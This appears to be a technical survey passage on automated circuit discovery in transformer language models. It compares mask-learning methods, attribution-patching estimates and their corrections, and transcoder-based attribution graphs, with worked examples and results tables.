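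A mask with tens of thousands of adjustable numbers could memorise its training prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues set aside separate test prompts, whereas earlier studies had scored circuits on the same prompts they used for the search. On the easiest cases, IOI with one template and the pronoun task, the three methods they compared had fairly similar results. On IOI with 30 templates, Edge Pruning did much better. With 200 training prompts and 96.6% of edges removed, its circuits had a KL divergence of 0.25, against 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. ACDC's circuit did worse than choosing at random between the two names, which gives a divergence of 0.69. Edge Pruning also matched ACDC's faithfulness with about 2.65 times fewer edges.

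Edge Pruning reproduced the model's output better than ACDC did, but its circuits were not much closer to the ones people had found. The area under the ROC curve, based on which nodes each method kept, was 0.83 for Edge Pruning and 0.81 for ACDC on IOI, and 0.92 and 0.96 on the comparison of years.

### A circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True) is". To test whether the model works out the answer the same way when given an instruction as when given three solved examples, they looked for a circuit in each case.

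| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Two random selections of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. Because the circuits overlap so much and each works fairly well on the other's prompts, the team concluded that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

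The circuits match the model less closely than their accuracy suggests. Each had almost the same accuracy as the model, but on its own kind of prompt, the instruction circuit gave the model's answer only 90% of the time, and the examples circuit about 91%. Most of the interpretation also remained to be done after the search. The team formed a conjecture about a small region of the graph, but said that a full account of the circuits would need much more analysis.

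### Cuts that only make sense together

Bhaskar and colleagues attribute their advantage over ACDC to interactions between edges. Suppose one edge raises the logit of "John" by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Cutting either one changes the output a lot, so ACDC keeps both. Lowering both masks by the same small amount barely changes the output and reduces the sparsity penalty, so gradient descent can remove the pair. Gradient descent can also compare edges with each other, whereas ACDC tests each edge in turn and may use up its tolerance on an early cut that shrinks the circuit only a little, when a later combination would have shrunk it more.

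Joint optimisation doesn't solve the problem of redundant heads. In the toy transformer where either of two heads was enough, subnetwork probing also found only one of them, along with some nodes that played no part. One head satisfies the metric, so the penalty on size favours dropping the other. Head importance scoring found neither head, because when both are active, a small change in either doesn't affect the model's output, and both gradients are therefore zero.

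### Other kinds of mask

Unlike Edge Pruning, DiscoGP (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024, *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*) masks the model's individual weights as well as its edges, and its training objective also covers the parts left out of the circuit. The objective has three terms. The first rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer, the second penalises the circuit's size, and the third pushes the rest of the model towards giving the possible answers equal probability once the circuit is removed. The third term builds a form of completeness test into the search, making it less likely to leave a working duplicate outside the circuit.

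DiscoGP replaces everything it removes with zeros, because Yu and colleagues want a circuit that can do the task by itself. ACDC's IOI circuit did badly by that standard, giving the right name on 51.6% of prompts. DiscoGP's circuit gave the right name on all of them, with about 2% of the edges and 2% of the weights. The revised version of the paper, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025), calls such a circuit a "sheaf".

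Yu and colleagues argue that corrupted values make the usual test too easy because they still contain information about the original prompt. On IOI, the clean and corrupted values on an edge had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But a good corrupted prompt should preserve everything except the detail under study, so a high similarity doesn't show that the answer leaks through. ACDC also chose its edges with corrupted values in place, so a circuit's failure with zeros doesn't show that ACDC failed at its own task. To find a part of the model that runs alone, researchers have to search with zeros in place.

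A circuit with few edges can still contain much of the model. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) found that Edge Pruning and edge attribution patching kept every MLP layer on every task tested. Its proposed method learns masks at several levels, from whole blocks down to single neurons, and removes the vast majority of MLP neurons.

In *IBCircuit*, the change is to the replacement values. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, wanted a search that needs no corrupted prompts, so they mixed each part's output *h* with random noise ε:

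λ · *h* + (1 − λ) · ε

The noise has the same mean and variance as the part's outputs across the current batch of prompts. The method learns λ for all parts together by minimizing the sum of KL divergence and a penalty on how much information gets through. This leaves little noise on the parts that the task needs and a lot on the rest. The analyst then keeps the parts with the highest λ.

On IOI, IBCircuit recovered the heads of the human-identified circuit better than ACDC, subnetwork probing and attribution patching did. It did worse than ACDC on the year-comparison task, and Bian and colleagues suggest that a task with many acceptable answers is harder to learn from. When they selected edges instead of heads, their circuits had lower KL divergence than those of ACDC and edge attribution patching on both tasks. They also count a higher logit difference as better, which is weaker evidence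 because a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's. Although the search needs no corrupted prompts, they used them to evaluate the finished circuits.

### When the mask builds its own solution

A mask's freedom to combine components helps it find good circuits, but it can also select combinations that the model never uses. Suppose that one head raises the correct name's logit by 3 and another always cancels it, while the Name Movers produce the actual logit difference of 3.5. A mask could keep the first head and drop both the second head and the Name Movers. The circuit would then score 3.0 and look faithful, but its answer would come from a head whose effect is always cancelled in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's output perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes it.

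They checked for this by cutting each edge of a finished circuit, once in the circuit and once in the full model. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. But some edges had a small but noticeable effect on the circuit and none on the model, perhaps because the model has a backup for them that the circuit lacks. They advise practitioners to test any finding from a circuit on the full model.

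Controls on a network with shuffled weights also suggest that masks can fit too freely. Subnetwork probing had some success in reproducing the original model's behaviour in these controls, which suggested to Conmy and colleagues that it is more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that aren't there.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested whether learning a mask could produce different circuits for the same task. They found one IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with DiscoGP's objective, masking only edges, then repeated the search with an added penalty for reusing that circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Both circuits scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt, and removing either from the model left accuracy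 at about 46%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for indirect object identification (IOI) coexist in the model during normal operation, but their results may have another explanation. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model can no longer do the task. Either both circuits need the 96 edges they share, or the second circuit works only when all other edges are removed, which never happens in the intact model. The test of success was also lenient, since the model only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

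The same team found an IOI circuit with just three edges, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of them. A path of three edges from input to output passes through at most two parts of the model, but the mechanism that Wang and colleagues traced needs at least three heads in sequence, to detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. The three-edge circuit must therefore work differently, so performing the task is not enough to identify an optimised mask as the model's mechanism.

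### Training a network to do the search

ACDC and the mask methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) asked whether a network could learn how to search for circuits and apply that to behaviours it wasn't trained on. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy chooses actions and learns from the resulting rewards.

The policy starts with 3,000 candidate edges, the highest-ranked by a gradient estimate. This shortlist resembles the first stage of *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), which hands its own to edge pruning. At each step, the policy sees a description of every edge and node, the edges still present and the current faithfulness. It can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the remaining edges out of one node, or stop. It can't restore an edge. Faithfulness is

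*f* = 1 − KL / KL(all edges cut)

so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an empty circuit. The value of a circuit with *k* edges left out of *K* is

Φ = *w*(1 − *k*/*K*) − λ · max(0, τ − *f*)

and the reward for a cut is the change in Φ. Here τ is a faithfulness target, which Khadka set to the faithfulness of the full shortlist. With his settings of *w* = 1, λ = 5 and *K* = 3,000, cutting 30 edges earns 0.01. If the cut also takes faithfulness 0.01 below the target, the penalty is 0.05 and the net reward is −0.04. If it costs only 0.001, the net reward is +0.005.

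Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small: four variants each of IOI, the comparison of years and the docstring task, with different sentence frames or function signatures. He then froze it and applied it to seven others, keeping the most faithful of a small number of attempts. In a second test, he gave the policy a short period of extra training on each new behaviour. The table compares the circuit sizes with those from ACDC, with faithfulness in brackets:

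| New behaviour | Edges, frozen policy | Edges after extra training | Edges, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 628 | 390 (0.99) | 67 (0.94) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 440 (0.94) | 163 (0.91) |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 (0.96) | 103 (0.94) |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 290 (0.92) | 108 (0.93) |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 700 (0.94) | 155 (0.92) |
| Country and capital | 753 | 650 (0.89) | 113 (0.72) |
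| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 (0.93) | 217 (0.94) |

The frozen policy's faithfulness ranged from 0.83 on the simple syllogism to nearly 1 on the pronoun task. To check that the earlier training had helped, Khadka trained new policies from scratch on each behaviour, for more than twice as long as the extra training. The new policies' circuits were 1.3 to 3.3 times larger. This size difference is good evidence that the earlier policy had learned something general about pruning. High faithfulness alone would be weak evidence when the shortlist is already faithful.

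The policy also did more than follow the gradient ranking. An equally large circuit made from the top-ranked edges would have left out 30% to 50% of the edges the policy kept, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours examined. The policy's circuits contained most or all of the components that earlier studies had named, such as 7 of 7 for the pronoun task and 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. These counts ignore extra components, though, and a circuit with several hundred edges can include many heads unrelated to the task.

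Khadka acknowledges that ACDC still finds smaller circuits. It did so on nine of the ten behaviours in his comparison, but never reached the target of 0.9 on the tenth, countries and capitals. Only the pruning carries over from one behaviour to the next. Each new behaviour still needs its own clean and corrupted prompts and its own gradient ranking, and the policy can't recover an edge that the ranking has left out. This restriction led Khadka to exclude induction from the study, because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small needed a shortlist of around 16,000 edges, more than the policy could handle.

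## Estimating the importance of every connection with gradients

The 3,000 candidate edges in Khadka's method came from a gradient estimate, which scores every edge in the graph at once. ACDC needs a separate run for each edge, but one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the metric with respect to every internal value. Multiplying a gradient by the change a patch would make to that value estimates the patch's effect. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed this shortcut and called it attribution patching. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used it to build a circuit search method called edge attribution patching (EAP).

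### Deriving the score

Let *L*(*e*) be the value of the metric when an edge carries *e* and the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. A patch replaces the clean value *e* with the corrupted value *e′*, so its true effect is *L*(*e′*) − *L*(*e*). A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curve by the straight line that touches it at one point, here the clean value:

*L*(*e′*) − *L*(*e*) ≈ (*e′* − *e*) · ∂*L*/∂*e*

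The right-hand side is the EAP score. Head importance scoring, one of the older methods that Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC, uses the same product for whole heads. To score every edge, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every node.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, save the outputs again and calculate the metric.
3. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradient at every node's input. A node adds up the values on its incoming edges, so this is also the gradient for each of those edges.
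4. For each edge, multiply the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.
5. Average the absolute scores over many prompt pairs and keep the *k* highest.

Suppose that an edge carries two numbers (in GPT-2 small it would carry 768). They are 2.0 and 1.0 on the clean prompt, and 0.5 and 1.5 on the corrupted one. The gradient of the logit difference is 0.4 for the first number and −0.2 for the second. The score is then

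(0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 + (1.5 − 1.0) × (−0.2) = −0.7

so EAP predicts that the patch will lower the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.8. If the real patch lowers it to 2.85, the estimate is good.

EAP can underestimate the importance of an edge that feeds the key of an attention head, a fault called saturation. When only one key changes, the head's attention to that position follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), where *s* measures how well the key matches the query compared with the other keys. If the logit difference is 4 times this attention weight and the patch lowers *s* from 6 to 0, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5 and the logit difference from 3.99 to 2.00, a change of −1.99. But the curve is almost flat at *s* = 6, where the slope of the logit difference is only 0.0099. The EAP score is therefore −6 × 0.0099 = −0.06, and the edge would rank near the bottom even though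 patching it halves the logit difference.

EAP also can't use KL divergence, the metric that worked best for ACDC. Nothing has been altered on the clean run, so the divergence is 0, its lowest possible value. A smooth function has a gradient of 0 at its lowest point, so every edge scores 0. Syed and colleagues instead used each task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI.

### Good circuits from poor estimates

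Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the IOI, year-comparison and docstring tasks, scoring both methods against the circuits people had found by hand. EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. This was surprising because EAP only approximates the patches that ACDC carries out.

The estimates were inaccurate, so accuracy does not explain the result. On the docstring task, which uses a small model, the team compared the scores with the effects of real patches. The *R*² was 0.27, meaning that the scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the real effects. The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, which the team took to mean that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two. For the most extreme edge, they moved the value gradually from clean to corrupted. The logit difference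 rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so a straight line from the clean end overestimated the change.

Part of the answer is probably that the test uses an ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all would not change the curve. An edge's score only has to be large enough to separate it from the thousands of edges that do very little. On IOI, only six edges outside the human-made circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

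They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better than EAP alone on the docstring task. ACDC can remove edges that EAP overrated, but it can't restore edges that EAP discarded. Estimates that are far too low therefore do more harm than estimates that are too high, and most later changes to EAP try to correct the low ones.

### Averaging gradients along the way

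Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with saturation by taking the gradient at several points. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients, a technique for finding which input words a prediction depends on. It mixes the token vectors of the two prompts in *m* steps, from mostly corrupted to fully clean, and averages the gradients:

score = (*e′* − *e*) · (1/*m*) Σ ∂*L*/∂*e*, with the *k*-th gradient taken at corrupted + (*k*/*m*)(clean − corrupted)

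They found that *m* = 5 was enough. When the same idea is applied directly to the saturated edge, the slopes at *s* = 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 are 0.71, 0.31, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01. Their average is 0.23, which changes the score from −0.06 to −1.39, closer to the true effect of −1.99. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because a mixed prompt gives a different output from the clean one and the gradient there is not zero.

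Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small and measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches its performance on corrupted prompts. EAP-IG scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP at every circuit size when the task was to name the country for a capital city, and about 0.1 higher for small circuits when it was to compare years. The difference was largest on subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are"), where EAP's circuits did not work at all until they had 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, EAP had picked so many heads without incoming edges that nothing remained once the team removed them. EAP had also scored the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer too low, and that edge is essential for high faithfulness.

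Neither EAP nor EAP-IG did well on IOI. With the logit difference as the metric, their circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. On another task, which asks for the category a word belongs to, circuits from EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness with 2,000 edges, while those from exact patching did not. Hanna and colleagues are suspicious of that result because EAP-IG may have scored well by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

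EAP-IG's scores correlated with the exact effects at above 0.8 on every task, more strongly than EAP's. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of the full list of edges was closer to the exact one. EAP-IG did better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, a few of which can decide whether a circuit works. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to find circuits for editing what a model knows. EAP-GP, a 2025 method, also addresses saturation.

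### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) looked for important nodes that attribution patching misses. They found two common causes of these misses, added a fix for each, and called the resulting method AtP\*.

One cause is the saturated attention in the example above. AtP\* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses gradients only from there on:

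score = (patched weights − clean weights) · ∂*L*/∂(weights)

For the saturated edge, the attention weight changes by −0.498. Multiplying this by 4, the effect per unit of attention, gives the correct effect of −1.99. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

The other cause is cancellation. A head may raise the right answer's logit directly and lower it through a later layer. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.80, for a total of 0.20. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the two cancel and the head scores 0. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds the absolute results and divides by one less than the number of layers. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 1.00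 and the other passes give 0, so the head scores 1.00/11, or about 0.09. This is still below the true 0.20, but the head no longer looks irrelevant.

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on the open Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many runs it took to find and confirm the most important nodes. Plain attribution patching already beat every alternative they tried, including patching nodes in blocks, and AtP\* missed fewer nodes. For attention nodes in the largest model, most of the improvement came from recalculating the attention weights. Blocking layers helped more with neurons. Of the three neurons it most clearly helped recover, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as cancellation would predict, but the third had no direct effect. Averaging over many prompts made this fix less useful, because effects that cancel on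 one prompt often don't on another.

### Replacing the gradient

In deep networks, the gradient at a single point can be too noisy to predict the effect of a full patch. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in the attribution patching product with a more stable coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique divides the output among the parts of a network, layer by layer, and tries to keep the total constant.

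RelP runs a backward pass that treats some quantities as constants. For example, before a part of the model reads the residual stream, a normalisation step divides the stream by a measure of its spread. A patch would change this divisor, but RelP holds it fixed. It also holds attention weights fixed and treats an MLP neuron's activation function as multiplication by a constant.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, but its advantage on attention outputs was smaller. One reason may be its rule for attention, which treats attention weights as fixed and so misses effects that travel through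 a head's queries or keys. The S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit, for example, work by changing the Name Movers' queries. Unlike attribution patching, RelP also requires users to choose suitable rules for each type of model.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents CD-T, a method that doesn't use gradients. CD-T splits the output of a chosen node into a relevant part β, usually its deviation from the average output, and an irrelevant part γ, usually the average itself. It then follows both parts through the later layers. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2 and adds 1, and the input is β = 3 plus γ = 1. The multiplication gives 6 and 2. CD-T divides the added 1 in the same 3:1 ratio, so the parts become 6.75 and 2.25, which sum to the layer's true output, 9. The size of β at a later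 node or at the logits measures the chosen node's influence there.

CD-T uses no gradients, so it works even when curves are flat or the metric's gradient is zero. It can also score a head separately at each token position. On IOI, the year-comparison task and the docstring task, it recovered the attention heads of the human-made circuits with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.97, higher than both ACDC and EAP. Its circuits matched the full model's performance with fewer heads than the ACDC and EAP circuits.

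Hsu and colleagues describe the equations as free of approximation, and the two parts always add up to the true value, but the division between them is partly a convention. When an attention head multiplies a query by a key, some of the result is the product of the relevant part of one and the irrelevant part of the other. CD-T assigns all of this to γ, although patching the node would change it. A node's β can therefore differ from the effect of patching the node.

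### Measuring the error and correcting it

None of these repairs tells the analyst which scores to distrust. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, published in June, derive a warning sign from the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = *e′* − *e*,

true effect = first-order score + ½ δᵀ*H*δ + remainder

where *H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes as the internal values change. Software can calculate the middle term with one extra backward pass, without ever building *H*. Zhang and Wang use the term to correct the score, and its size relative to the score as a measure of reliability:

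*R* = |½ δᵀ*H*δ| / |first-order score|

A value well below 1 suggests that the score is sound. Near 1, the error may be as large as the score itself.

For the saturated edge, the middle term is −0.18, so *R* is about 3, a clear warning. But the correction only changes the score from −0.06 to −0.24, because the patch goes far beyond the region where the Taylor expansion is accurate. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into smaller steps and correct each one. With five steps, the estimate for this edge is −1.95, compared with a true value of −1.99.

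Zhang and Wang also investigated the source of the error and concluded that most of it arises in the later layers, rather than in the patched part itself, such as a neuron with a sharply curved activation function. The curvature of the whole network along the direction of the patch was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Corrections based on local curvature produced errors above 750%. Zhang and Wang therefore consider local fixes incomplete, and they count AtP\* among these fixes. However, their main comparison leaves out AtP\* because it scores different units.

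The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, comparison of years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
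| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too costly |

The correction works very well on IOI in two of the models. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, even five steps leave an error of almost half the range, so the correction does not guarantee an accurate score.

In GPT-2 small, the method helped with head 4.11, one of the Previous Token Heads in the IOI circuit. The head ranked 7th by exact patching but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its *R* was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. However, the warning produces many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the scores that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the scores it flagged were that wrong.

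In October, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reported that on any one prompt, the errors in many components' scores have the same sign. Its method patches a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error and adds it to every unchecked score. For example, if the true effects in the sample exceed the scores by 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30, every unchecked score goes up by 0.04. The method then uses the rest of its budget to patch the components with the largest scores exactly.

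With 256 exact patches per layer, this correction reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on IOI and 26% on factual recall, compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest scores. But both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction mostly improves the estimates of smaller effects.

The method can also estimate each component's typical error from earlier prompts and correct for it. This cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but raised it by 52% on IOI in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. The earlier patches had covered only components with large scores, and Zhang, Zheng and Wang think this biased the correction.

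### Ranking heads without corrupted prompts

Attribution patching and its corrections all estimate what a patch would do, so they need a corrupted prompt to supply the new value. The *Beyond Patching* method of Zhang and colleagues, from November 2026, looks instead for what the gradients of similar prompts have in common. It works in three stages:

1. For each of 100 examples of a task, calculate the gradient of the metric with respect to the model's weights and average it over five paraphrases. The averaging weakens anything that depends on the wording.
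2. Group the weights by layer and by type (attention or MLP). In each group, use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to keep the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total strength.
3. Score each head by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply by how consistently the group's gradients point the same way.

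On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting rankings were about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG. On IOI, EAP-IG did just as well at the top of the list, where its first ten heads were all in the known circuit. Rankings based only on the size of the same gradients, or only on how well their directions agreed, did much worse, so the search for shared directions seems to matter.

The method gives less detail than EAP because it ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices, not edges. It still needs a contrast between answers. The metric for IOI is the logit difference, so the analyst has to name a wrong answer even though no prompt leads to it.

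### Choosing a method and checking its scores

The choice depends mainly on what the analyst wants to score and which fault is most likely:

| Situation | Starting point | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Edges between heads and MLP layers, or KL divergence as the metric | EAP-IG | Hanna and colleagues |
| Attention heads' queries and keys, one pair of prompts | AtP\* | Kramár and colleagues |
| The same, averaged over many prompts | Attribution patching with recalculated attention weights | Kramár and colleagues |
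| Single neurons, averaged over many prompts | Plain attribution patching | Kramár and colleagues |
| MLP outputs or the residual stream in a deep model | RelP, or exact patching if there are few parts to test | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues |
| Heads at particular positions, or a metric with zero gradient | CD-T | Hsu and colleagues |
| No suitable corrupted prompt | Shared gradient directions | Zhang and colleagues |

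Whichever method produced the scores, a limited number of exact patches can show how far to trust them:

1. **Patch the highest-ranked parts one at a time.** This exposes overrated parts, and it is cheap because the list is short.
2. **Patch a random sample from the whole ranking.** Sort the parts by score, divide them into equal groups and draw the same number from each. In the tests by Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 32 or 64 parts gave most of the benefit. The top of the list can't stand in for this sample. When they corrected the unchecked scores by the median error of the highest-ranked neurons, the average error on IOI almost doubled.
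3. **Look for important parts among the low scores.** Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of low-ranked nodes and compare the groups that contain a given node with those that don't. The difference estimates the node's own effect, and a statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed. The calculation assumes that the effects of different nodes roughly add up.
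4. **Patch any part with a high *R*.** This is a good use of any remaining budget, particularly for parts close to the cut-off for the circuit.

These checks show whether a score matches the effect of patching one part, but that effect can differ from the part's importance. If two heads are redundant, like the pair in Conmy and colleagues' toy transformer, patching either one alone has no effect, so an accurate score for each is zero. The analyst has to patch both together to find them.

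## Building circuits from learned features and single neurons

The circuits described so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers. Such a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour almost perfectly and still explain little, because each head or layer has many unrelated functions. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, so knowing that the layer is in the circuit doesn't show what it contributes to the task.

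A diagram of heads also doesn't show what the position signal in the IOI circuit encodes. Researchers who later split the attention layers' outputs into smaller units concluded that the model tracks whether a name comes before or after the word "and", rather than the names' positions as such.

### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The single neuron is the obvious smaller unit, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

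Suppose a model has to store three features in two numbers. It can give the features directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later part of the model takes the dot product of the stored pair with that feature's direction and treats negative results as zero. When only the first feature is active, the stored pair is (1, 0) and the three results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which are correctly read as 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are active together, the pair is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But the first number is non-zero for all three features, so a researcher can't give it a single meaning by looking at it alone.

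A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It is a second network that converts a vector *x* of the model's internal values into a much longer list of feature activations *f*, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*), *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second pushes most features to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer active features, which are usually easier to interpret, but it makes the reconstruction worse.

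Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built the first automated pipeline for finding circuits of features learned by sparse autoencoders. They estimated each feature's effect on the metric with integrated gradients and kept the features above a threshold. The circuit could also include error terms, which represent whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The features were easier to interpret than attention heads, but according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), these circuits need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour.

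Sparse autoencoders also make it hard to follow a computation through an MLP layer. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), a feature is usually a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The effect of one feature on another through the layer therefore changes from prompt to prompt. Their alternative, the transcoder, imitates the layer instead of describing its values. It reads the layer's input *x* and learns to predict the layer's output:

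‖MLP(*x*) − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

Each feature now reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another. At a given token position, the direct connection between two features is a fixed number, the dot product of the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads.

### From one prompt to an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers on tracing circuits with transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. The method produces an attribution graph for a single prompt and requires no corrupted prompt, whereas the methods in earlier sections search for one circuit that serves a whole set of prompts.

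The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If *x*(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and *y*(ℓ) is the MLP output there, the transcoder computes

*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

*ŷ*(ℓ) = Σ *D*(*k*→ℓ) *a*(*k*), summed over layers *k* = 1 to ℓ

JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it alone. Training minimises

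Σ ‖*ŷ*(ℓ) − *y*(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* · ‖*Dᵢ*‖ · *aᵢ*)

where the first sum runs over layers and the second over all features, *Dᵢ* is everything that feature *i* writes, and *c* is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

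Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graph because each feature can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents this as a chain of near-identical features. On a prompt that asks which country Copenhagen is in, per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer.

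The second step is to replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder. In an 18-layer research model, the best version of this replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The team excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original, partly because its errors build up from layer to layer.

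The team therefore builds a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token position, it adds back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. It also freezes the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation at the values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the local model's output matches the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

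Freezing these quantities makes the effects between features linear. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the added errors. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *aₛ* · *w*(*s*→*t*)

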